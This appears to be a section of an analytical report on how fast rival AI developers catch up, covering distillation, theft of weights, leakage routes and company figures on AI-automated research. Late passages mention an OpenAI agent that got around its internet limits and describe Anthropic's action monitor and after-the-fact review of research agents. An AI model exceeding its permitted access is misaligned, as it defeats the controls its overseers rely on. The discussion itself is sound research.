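DeepSeek's R1 is the best-known example of a follower catching up. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers, which made o1-preview much better than earlier models at mathematics and programming. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model on 20 November, 69 days after o1-preview. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's release, it released R1 with its weights and a paper explaining the method.

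OpenAI had given its rivals some important information when it announced the model. It said the model learned to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. It also published charts showing that scores kept rising with more of this training and with more time to think. But it did not publish the training method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users, except in a few examples.

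DeepSeek had to work out the rest. It trained its own V3 model on problems whose answers a program could check, such as mathematics questions and coding tasks. For the version called R1-Zero, it used no worked examples of reasoning. That model's score on a hard American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, close to the 74.4% that OpenAI had reported for o1. DeepSeek used a reinforcement-learning algorithm that it had published in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. DeepSeek also described two approaches that had failed, including one that scored each step of the reasoning separately.

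R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek began R1's training with a few thousand readable examples. It then alternated reinforcement learning with further training on answers it had selected. OpenAI had shown that this kind of training worked and had given DeepSeek a score to aim at, but DeepSeek seems to have worked out most of the method itself.

The division is uncertain. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek later denied training R1 on OpenAI's reasoning, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI models. V3 may therefore have learned something from OpenAI's models before the reasoning work began.

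Other developers' results make independent rediscovery more plausible. Google released an experimental reasoning model in December 2024, and the Chinese developer Moonshot published a method similar to DeepSeek's on the day DeepSeek released R1. It is unlikely that all of them needed to copy OpenAI's outputs. By late 2024 many groups had strong base models and knew about reinforcement learning, so what they mostly lacked may have been the knowledge that it worked at scale.

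But 130 days is how long it took to match o1 on only a few kinds of problem. On Epoch AI's index, o1 scores about 142 points, as does the improved R1 that DeepSeek released at the end of May 2025, more than five months after the full o1. By then OpenAI had a newer model, o3, which it announced on 20 December 2024, a month before the first R1 appeared, and released in April 2025. Epoch AI found no Chinese model ahead of o3 in a comparison that included models from late November 2025, but Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed it in January 2026. Chinese developers therefore took between seven and nine and a half months after o3's release to pass it, even though DeepSeek had published a detailed recipe for reasoning models.

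Counting from the announcement adds another four months. Lags between released models are accurate measures of the real lead only if both developers wait equally long before releasing. In general,

$$\text{actual lead} = \text{lag between releases} + \text{leader's delay} - \text{follower's delay}.$$

Comparing release dates can understate a developer's lead. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. If the first Chinese model to surpass it was released a month after its own training ended, OpenAI's actual lead was about 20 months, rather than the 14 months between the two releases. Recent delays between training and release are harder to establish because developers seldom say when they finished a model they have not released.

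### Shared progress and private technique

How fast a follower catches up depends partly on why it was behind. It may have lacked knowledge that only the leader had, or it may have known the same methods but had fewer machines. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate these two causes using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

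They predicted each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from four things: the compute used to train it, the period in which it came out, the company that made it, and whatever was left over. Their equation is

$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + 0.79\,\log_{10} c + \delta + \nu + \varepsilon.$$

Here $y$ is the score, as a proportion and corrected for guessing, and $c$ is training compute. The period effect $\delta$ captures progress that all developers shared. The company effect $\nu$ is the "secret sauce", meaning anything that makes a company's models consistently better than their compute would predict. The remainder, $\varepsilon$, is specific to one model. Since ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the left-hand side, any of the effects can be turned into an equivalent amount of compute. For example, a company effect of $\nu$ is worth a factor of

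$$10^{\nu/0.79}.$$

Shared progress raised efficiency by a factor of 7.5 between the first period (ending in September 2023) and the last (beginning in July 2024). Company effects varied more. DeepSeek was about 2.3 times as efficient as a typical small developer, and Microsoft was about 60 times as efficient.

That range overstates the effect of private technique, because some of it comes from having a better model to learn from, which a follower may also have. The largest effects belong to companies known for small models. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text written by larger ones. Nvidia, whose effect is about as large, made its Minitron models by cutting down a bigger model and distilling the original into what remained. The study's figures for training compute leave out the compute used for the larger models.

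The estimates for companies at the frontier are too imprecise to show much. The central estimate for OpenAI is about 10 times the efficiency of a small developer, but the range within one standard error runs from 1.4 to almost 80 times. Among the larger models from major developers, OpenAI's estimated efficiency is about four times that of Google or DeepSeek. The standard errors are about as large as those differences, so OpenAI may have had no advantage.

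Compute explains most of the progress in the best scores. Between Llama 2 70B, the top model of the first period, and GPT-4.5, the top model of the last, training compute rose about 5,000-fold and the score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%. That is a gain of 2.5 on the equation's scale. Extra compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and company technique 0.3. GPT-4.5 was unusually inefficient for an OpenAI model, which subtracted 1.3. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company is likely to stay ahead without superior access to compute.

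Technique mattered much more at lower levels of capability. Shared progress and company technique contributed about equally to a 50-fold fall in the compute that major developers needed to score 15%. A leader's methods may therefore spread quickly through small, cheap models while followers remain unable to build the best model.

The data have two weaknesses that bear on automated research. The figure for GPT-4.5's training compute is an outside estimate, because OpenAI does not disclose it, though compute remained the main factor when all such estimates were removed. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models because they had no data on the compute those models use while answering. When the ten excluded models were added, frontier progress appeared to depend less on scale. Reasoning was the largest change in technique during those years, so the study may miss the clearest case of a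 private method producing a lead.

The equation also gives each company a single effect for the whole period. If OpenAI was a year ahead in 2023 and level by 2025, the equation averages the two and puts the change into the remainders. Those remainders are large. Within a single company, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. Some of that spread is due to specialisation and luck, but some could be due to private advances that lasted only until rivals found them.

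### Catching up with less computing power

Followers often have fewer chips than the leader, but as algorithms become more efficient, they can match the leader's earlier models with less compute. Up to 2023, the measured efficiency gain was roughly threefold a year, counting only a model's initial training. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would need about two years to train a model as good as the leader's current one, though recent followers have been much quicker.

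The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, offers an explanation in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The analysis distinguishes progress at the frontier from catch-up progress, which is how fast developers learn to reproduce an existing capability. For several levels of capability, it identifies each model that reached the level with less training compute than any previous model had, then fits a line through those models to estimate how fast the compute requirement fell. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes improvements made after initial training.

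The median rate across the levels was 16-fold a year. An average weighted by the researcher's judgement of which levels had the best data was about 60-fold. The researcher forecast a rate of roughly 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. The next table shows what these rates would mean for a follower with a tenth of the leader's training compute.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Months until a tenth is enough |
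|---:|---:|
| 2-fold | 40 |
| 3-fold | 25 |
| 16-fold | 10 |
| 60-fold | 7 |
| 200-fold | 5 |

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepted that threefold was too low for catch-up progress, but doubted that the method was reliable enough to support a much more precise figure. Developers may have trained later models with the tests in mind, which would make the models look more efficient than they are. Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer, which offsets some of the compute saved in training. A follower with few chips could then have enough compute to train a model as good as the leader's but not to run many copies of it, and the number of copies matters a great deal for automated research.

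Comparing two recent models gives a rate near the lower of MIRI's two main figures. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, from April 2026, scores almost the same on Epoch AI's index as GPT-5, from August 2025. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used about a seventh of the training compute. Over eight and a half months, that works out to a fall of about 15-fold a year in the compute needed for a given score. This is only a rough check, because the compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative and DeepSeek may have been more efficient than OpenAI all along.

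If catch-up progress is about 16-fold a year, a private technique worth a factor of four, like OpenAI's uncertain advantage over DeepSeek, would last about six months. At threefold a year, it would last about 15 months. The faster rate fits the observed lags better, though followers and leaders also differ in how much compute they have.

The estimate combines what followers learned from the leader, what they discovered themselves and what everyone learned from published research. It therefore can't be used as the spillover rate in the earlier growth model, which covers only the first of these. If a leader became more secretive, followers would catch up more slowly, but the size of the slowdown can't be estimated from this record.

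### Lags since AI began to share the research

Nearly all of these lags come from years when people did most of the research at every developer. If automation were already helping leaders pull away, the gap should have widened recently. Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models trail did grow slightly, from three months and about 7 points in October 2025 to four months and 8 points in early 2026. But the interval for the newer gap includes the older figure, and the newer estimate covers only five months. Chinese developers also faced American restrictions on buying advanced chips, which could slow them whether or not AI was doing the leader's research.

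The gap in points could also grow while the lag in months stays the same, if progress speeds up. Four months of progress is almost 5 points at the frontier's recent pace, compared with 2 points at the rate of 6 points a year that Epoch AI found for models without reasoning.

The larger difficulty is that the leader and follower in these cases used much the same kind of researcher. After o1-preview was released, OpenAI took 99 days to announce o3 and DeepSeek took 130 days to release R1, so the follower was working at nearly the leader's pace. If automation had made only OpenAI three times as fast, and it had kept announcing a new generation every 33 days, it would have announced three successors to o1-preview before R1 came out. If DeepSeek had also worked three times as fast, it would have released R1 after about 43 days, when OpenAI would have announced only one successor.

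## How advances reach rivals, and what automation changes

A follower whose research is slower than the leader's depends heavily on what it can get from the leader. It can hire the leader's staff, read its papers, study or distil its products, or steal its secrets. Some advances also pass through suppliers that serve both companies. The earlier growth model combined all these routes into a single leakage rate, but automation would probably speed up some of them and slow down others.

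### Staff who change employer

xAI sued OpenAI over eight employees who had left to join it at around the same time. xAI accused two of them of stealing source code before they left, while they were talking to an OpenAI recruiter (Engadget, *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed*). Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026, finding that xAI had not alleged that OpenAI induced anyone to steal, or that the former employees used stolen secrets in their new jobs (Brittain, 2026, *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now*).

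xAI amended its complaint, and in June Lin dismissed it again, this time for good. Asking a new hire to talk about past work, she ruled, does not amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). The case never reached trial, so nobody has established what OpenAI learned from these people, if anything. But the ruling suggests that developers can learn a good deal from the people they hire without breaking the law.

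Taking files is much riskier. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving cars who later worked for Uber, downloaded thousands of files from a Google server. The US Department of Justice reports that a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison and ordered him to pay about $756,000 to Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project.

Researchers who leave for a rival can legally take mostly what they remember, and automation would make that a smaller share of the leading developer's findings. Suppose a researcher can absorb 50 useful findings a year. That is 5% of the total at a laboratory that makes 1,000 findings a year, but only 0.5% at one whose AI systems make 10,000.

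The findings would also go out of date sooner. If changing jobs and settling in takes three months, a leader working at ten times today's pace would make as much progress in that time as now takes two and a half years.

Some knowledge would keep its value longer, particularly knowledge of how to build and supervise the AI researchers. A follower that had not yet automated its research might gain more from one person who knew this than it gains from a star researcher today. Automated research also leaves detailed records, because the systems log their experiments and results. An employee could take far more by copying those records than by remembering them, but copying them would be theft.

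### Published methods and released products

In June 2017, researchers at Google published *Attention Is All You Need*, which described the transformer, a new neural network design for processing text that became the central idea behind today's language models. The paper made the design freely available to Google's rivals, and OpenAI used it to build its first GPT model, released a year later.

Companies let their scientists publish partly because scientists want credit for their work and may refuse to join an employer that forbids publishing. This reason would matter less if AI systems did most of the research, since a developer doesn't have to recruit AI systems. A follower's AI researchers could also read each new paper and test its method within days, so published advances would spread faster than they do now. That would give the leader another reason to publish less.

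A leader can't hide a product the same way, because customers have to use it. Tests of a new model sometimes reveal more than the developer intended. Rivals could train on a reasoning model's intermediate steps, for example, so developers now usually conceal them.

In early July 2026, independent security researchers tested products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and recovered reasoning that the companies had meant to hide. The same attacks stopped working after the researchers reported the weakness, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. The researchers obtained a record of how each model worked through a task, but not the training methods that made the model good at it.

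Automation should make this kind of study much quicker. A follower could have thousands of automated researchers test a new product on the day of its release, guess how the leader built it, and try out the guesses. But automation may also make the guessing harder. When a model's abilities come from one large idea, such as training on problems with checkable answers, a rival may work out the idea from the results. If automated researchers improved the model through ten thousand small changes, a rival could work out very few of them from its answers.

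Nor can a follower study a product before the leader releases it, however fast its AI researchers work.

### Distillation

Distillation can transfer some of a model's abilities without revealing how its developer trained it. American developers say that Chinese developers have distilled their models on a large scale and against their terms. In a February 2026 memo to Congress, seen by Bloomberg News and described by the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories. Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models, which it does not sell in China.

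Anthropic made further accusations in September, also naming Alibaba, Xiaomi and others. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* summarises these accusations. The table gives some of Anthropic's figures.

| Accused developer | Date of accusation | Exchanges with Claude | What the developer allegedly sought |
|---|---|---:|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and Claude's grading of other answers |
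| Moonshot | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, use of tools and computers |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools |
| Moonshot | September 2026 | Over 23 million, from May to July | Training data, including Claude's reasoning |

The MiniMax case shows how quickly a rival can start using this route. Anthropic says it released a new model while it was still watching the campaign, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax would still have had to train on the answers it collected.

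At the end of September, OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot, saying that people associated with the company were behind the core of a July campaign to extract hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models. It counted 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users over two days, but did not say how many succeeded. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) points out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence of Moonshot's involvement.

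Moonshot had denied in July that its Kimi K3 model was produced by distillation. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who found no evidence for the charge and pointed to the model's technical innovations. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell.

China's commerce ministry rejected all the American accusations as groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

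Both sides have an interest in the answer. Anthropic supports American limits on chip exports to China and argues that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. If that is true, Chinese progress is poor evidence that the limits have failed.

Anthropic's detailed account makes it fairly likely that large-scale collection took place, but the number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much the followers gained. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges reported in February, but it had begun R1's training with only a few thousand readable examples, so 150,000 well-chosen exchanges could matter a good deal. Training the same model with and without the collected answers would measure the gain better, but nobody has published such a comparison for these models.

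A White House memo from April 2026, described by ASIS International, warned that distillation can produce models that appear to match the originals on selected tests. If so, measured lags are short partly because of distillation, and the true lags are longer.

Developers have become better at stopping distillation. Anthropic said early evidence showed its new safeguards cut the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. If the same reduction applied to Moonshot's 23 million exchanges, between 230,000 and 2.3 million would remain.

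IBTimes UK also repeats unnamed sources' claim that the safeguards only pushed DeepSeek and Moonshot towards OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Nobody has published technical evidence for this. But the problem it describes is real, because a follower can distil whichever strong model has the weakest protection. A developer far ahead of its rivals would not have this problem, since no other company would be selling anything as good.

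The Chinese developers allegedly sought skills that AI research also requires, namely coding and using tools over many steps. If a leader sold access to its best automated researcher, a follower might train a cheaper imitation and run it without paying the leader again.

That would probably be harder than copying a chatbot. A research project may run for days before anyone knows whether it was a good idea, so each example would cost far more to collect than a short answer to a coding question. The follower could also only copy the model on sale, which might be a generation behind the one the leader used for its own research.

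### Stolen documents and stolen models

The best-documented theft of AI secrets involved computing infrastructure rather than models. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says the material contained designs for Google's AI chips and networking cards, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer.

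While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China. A document he circulated in November 2023 referred to Google's computing platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The copying had begun about 18 months earlier, and the replica was still a plan. Having the documents did not quickly give the company a supercomputer. Building one also takes money, chips and experienced engineers.

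In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he received a day less than a year in prison for the trade secret thefts. His lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement, and he is appealing. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him, as Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

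A thief who takes a model's weights needs much less time to benefit from them, because the model already works. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them online for anyone to download. The leak shows that outsiders with suitable computers can use a leaked model almost immediately. It is little evidence of how well a developer can guard a model that it keeps to itself, because Meta had already shared LLaMA quite widely.

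*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), from the American research institute RAND, identifies 38 ways an attacker might obtain a model's weights. It defines five levels of security, ranging from one that should stop amateurs to one that should withstand a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. Nevo and colleagues recommended keeping weights on fewer systems and giving fewer people access, but thought that protection against the strongest attackers would need much more investment over several years.

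The size of a model's weights helps a developer protect them from theft. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. If the developer let only a gigabyte a day leave the machines that hold it, copying the model out would take almost three years. In May 2025, Anthropic announced limits on outgoing data as part of a new security standard, though that standard did not aim to stop states that specifically targeted the company.

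Limits of this kind do little to protect methods. A training technique may take only a few pages to describe, and Ding's 2,000 pages would fit easily on a phone. A developer could therefore keep its models secure and still lose the ideas behind them.

AI is also making attackers faster. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who used Claude to break into companies. In one case they went from first access to bulk theft within hours, and in another they took more than a terabyte from a technology provider, roughly the size of the trillion-parameter model in the example. The victims were ordinary businesses, which are presumably easier targets than a leading AI developer. Defenders can use AI too, and the evidence doesn't show which side gains more.

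Automation changes a developer's internal security in two opposite ways. Fewer people may need access to the code and models, leaving fewer to bribe or deceive. But the AI systems doing the research also need access, and an attacker might manipulate them. OpenAI's trouble with an agent that got around its internet limits suggests that these systems may also cause a leak without any attacker.

Today, a follower that steals a leading model gets a product to use or sell. If the model could do AI research, the theft would have much greater consequences, because the follower would get the leader's automated research workforce, limited only by the number of copies it could afford to run.

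A follower that simply used the stolen model would soon be behind again. If the leader were improving at ten times a threefold yearly rate, its efficiency would rise in two months by a factor of

$$3^{10 \times 2/12} \approx 6.2.$$

But a follower that used the stolen model for research, with as many machines as the leader, might improve at nearly the leader's pace. One theft would then be enough for it to catch up and stay close.

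### Shared suppliers

Developers also buy from many of the same companies. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese developer SenseTime trained its models partly on records of conversations with Claude that it had bought from data vendors. If so, SenseTime got Claude's answers without needing an account. Anthropic's safeguards can catch whoever collects such answers, but they cannot stop a vendor from selling answers it already has.

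Cloud companies create a similar difficulty because they resell leading models. Anthropic found that distillers had spread their requests across its own service and outside cloud platforms. OpenAI said its next step was to give models hosted by partners the same protection as its own products.

A break-in at one supplier can expose many of its customers. In a case from Anthropic's September report, attackers broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 organisations that used it. AI developers use outside software too, although they may keep their most valuable secrets away from it.

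Automation would probably make developers less dependent on the outside firms they pay to write training problems and grade answers. A firm that works for several developers learns what each of them wants, which can give rivals hints about a leader's work. Rivals would lose that source if the leader's AI systems wrote and graded the problems instead. The leader would still depend on chipmakers and often on cloud companies, which learn how each customer arranges its machines and may build what they learn into products for all their customers.

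### Which routes could keep pace with the leader

No study has measured how quickly advances spread from a developer whose AI systems do most of its research, so any answer is an inference from the cases above.

If a follower has capable AI researchers of its own, imitation should speed up wherever the delay is mostly thinking and programming. This includes copying published methods and released products, and distilling a model once it is on sale. Breaking into computers may also become faster.

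Hiring should speed up least, because people still need time to resign, move and settle in. The leader chooses when to publish and release, and a faster follower cannot bring those dates forward.

Even if AI made imitation ten times as fast, this waiting could keep the whole process slow. Suppose a rival now takes six months to match an advance, spending three months waiting for a release and three working out and repeating what the leader did. If the second part becomes ten times as fast, the total falls to 3.3 months, so advances spread only about 1.8 times as fast. With that speed-up, the leader in the earlier leakage example, if its research were ten times as fast, would have about 14 times the efficiency of a follower that had not automated its research.

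While developers are close together, competition could push them to release models sooner, and each release would give the others something to study. But a leader well ahead could publish nothing and sell only older models. Its rivals would have to learn about its advances mainly from former employees, whose knowledge would quickly go out of date, and through theft. How long the lead lasted might then depend more on the leader's security than on its rivals' research.

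## What developers report about their automated research

A developer that keeps its AI research system from rivals lengthens its lead only if that system is better than the ones rivals already have. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published figures on how much of their work AI does. Most of these figures come from the companies themselves, and a large share of work done by AI does not necessarily mean research is going much faster.

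### The share of work that AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Before Anthropic launched its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic counted lines merged into its production code that it could trace to Claude. It considers the figure conservative, because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

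Google says AI wrote 75% of its new code. The figure was 50% when its parent company, Alphabet, reported results for the last quarter of 2025 (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, 2026). Google also writes code for maps, phones and email, so the figure is weak evidence about AI research.

The share of code written by AI is hard to convert into a gain in speed. Suppose engineers used to spend 40% of their time writing code, and AI now writes 80% of that code without taking any of their time. That frees 32% of their working day, so they can do about 1.5 times as much work. The real gain would be smaller, because someone has to check what the AI wrote.

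In September, Anthropic introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI "collaborates" at AL3, doing large parts of a task under close direction, and "leads" at AL4, completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

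Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90%, so collaborating was still much more common than leading. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked at AL5, which would require it to find the problem itself, solve it and deploy the solution.

Anthropic calculated the index from internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate them. It acknowledges that the industry has no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The index may also depend on how the company divides its work into tasks. If Claude took over many small tasks and people kept a few difficult ones, the index could rise steeply without research speeding up much.

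OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern". In *Research acceleration* (2026), it defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

OpenAI also said that the share of its research computing power spent running models that write code for its own staff ("internal coding inference") had risen 100-fold in six months. The share cannot exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. The multiple does not show whether it is now 2% or 50%.

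### How much faster research has become

Anthropic has provided the most evidence on speed, and the estimates get smaller as they get closer to measuring AI progress itself.

| What increased at Anthropic | Comparison | Gain | Basis |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day | Second quarter of 2026 with 2024 | 8-fold | Count of lines |
| Output per person | Early 2026 with having no AI | About 4-fold | Poll of 130 staff |
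| Speed of research | August 2026 with having no AI | Less than 2-fold | Company's judgement |
| Rate of progress in capability | Since October 2025 with the previous 19 months | About 2-fold | Outside assessment |

Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code is almost certainly an overstatement of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and ignores quality.

The fourfold figure, which Cunningham and colleagues used to calculate whether research already accelerates itself, comes from a March 2026 poll of research staff. It asked how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, on the kinds of project they would have done anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. Some people may not have thought carefully about the question, and METR has found that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

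The poll also left out work that nobody would have done without AI. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were presumably worth much less to Anthropic than four years of an engineer's normal work, since it had not thought them worth that much time before.

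In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and recommended that the company reframe the questions in its staff surveys, ask more people and offer finer choices of answer. METR said it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had seen only the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion partly because of its own tests, and partly because nobody had publicly reported that the model, Claude Opus 4.6, had automated any key area of research. Outsiders can make such reports only about models they can use.

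In August, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but did not yet believe the speed had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In September it again found no sustained twofold acceleration caused by AI. A doubling matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress, at the average 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

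METR then investigated the question with access to Anthropic's internal data and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The blogger thezvi summarises its main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). METR estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's work on AI research had probably caused most of the acceleration.

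METR's estimate is compatible with Anthropic's. If progress doubled and AI was responsible for 60% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.6 times as fast. That is below Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration and close to the estimate of at least 1.5 times that the company gave with Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, nevertheless thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Both views are reasonable because METR's interval is so wide.

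thezvi adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That takes about a year of data, with a large margin of error, and extends it to a kind of research that no developer has yet achieved. The estimate itself deserves more attention. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and some observers whom CSET describes regard AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. A doubling caused mostly by AI would be hard to reconcile with that view.

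A fourfold gain per person and a twofold gain in progress could both be right. In the research equation, with everything else held constant, the two figures imply a $\lambda$ of one half, since

$$4^{0.5} = 2.$$

In that case, people would produce much more, but some of their output would duplicate other work or wait for experiments. Inflated survey answers or a shortage of people to check results would produce the same pattern. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck, and that its staff now have far more ideas and new tools than the company can pursue.

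### What agents can do without people

The remaining human work seems to be mainly choosing problems and judging results, since AI agents do very well when a developer gives them a number to improve. This work matters for competition because rivals can still hire the people who do it.

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI system while keeping the code working. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns against treating these speedups as real savings in training, because they depend on how inefficient the original code was.

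Agents have also done well on a more open problem. Anthropic had a team of them work on how a weak AI model could reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a performance gap that a strong model closed when trained by a weak one. The gap was the difference between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of it in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

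In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research tasks without a score. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering and wrote up the results, but the researchers who had written the original papers rejected both write-ups. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar.

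Two papers are a very small sample, and the original authors might have been hard to please on a question they had spent months studying. But the result contrasts sharply with the supervision experiment, because the engineering succeeded in both and the judgement of what was worth doing apparently did not.

Anthropic has tried to measure directly how well Claude chooses the next step in research. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated the model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview. In 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the model's suggestion better only about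 20% of the time.

A follower with excellent researchers therefore still has an advantage that the leader cannot get by running more copies of Claude. It is unclear how long this advantage will last. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, which would make rare insights less valuable than they seem.

### Which parts are private

A developer's automated research depends on models that it also sells, models that only its own staff can use, and the tools, data and working methods it has built around them. Rivals' access differs greatly across these three categories.

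Much of the automation in the published figures comes from models that are on sale. Anthropic sells Claude Code, OpenAI sells Codex and Google offers Antigravity, so each company has its own coding agents and could also buy the others', subject to contract terms like OpenAI's. A developer whose AI writes 80% of its code therefore has no obvious advantage over one whose AI writes 75%.

Outsiders have less access to models in internal use than to released ones. Anthropic's staff, for example, could use Mythos Preview before outsiders could. METR's assessment covered both internal and released models, and thezvi reports that including the newest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times. Someone looking only at released models could argue that capability jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and that the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged.

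The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with METR's interval. But faster progress makes release dates an even less reliable measure of a developer's lead. At the frontier's recent pace, a three-month delay in releasing a model corresponds to 3.5 points on Epoch's index. At twice that pace, it corresponds to 7 points, nearly the whole gap Epoch measured between open-weight models and the frontier.

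Tools and methods are the hardest to observe from outside. Mint reports that in August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and that month it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, but people see only about 50 of them. A follower that bought access to Claude would get neither these tools nor the records they produce. Those records could be valuable because a developer might train its next model on examples of successful and failed research.

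Anthropic evidently thinks some of this is worth protecting. It had the right to remove confidential information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the deletions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk.

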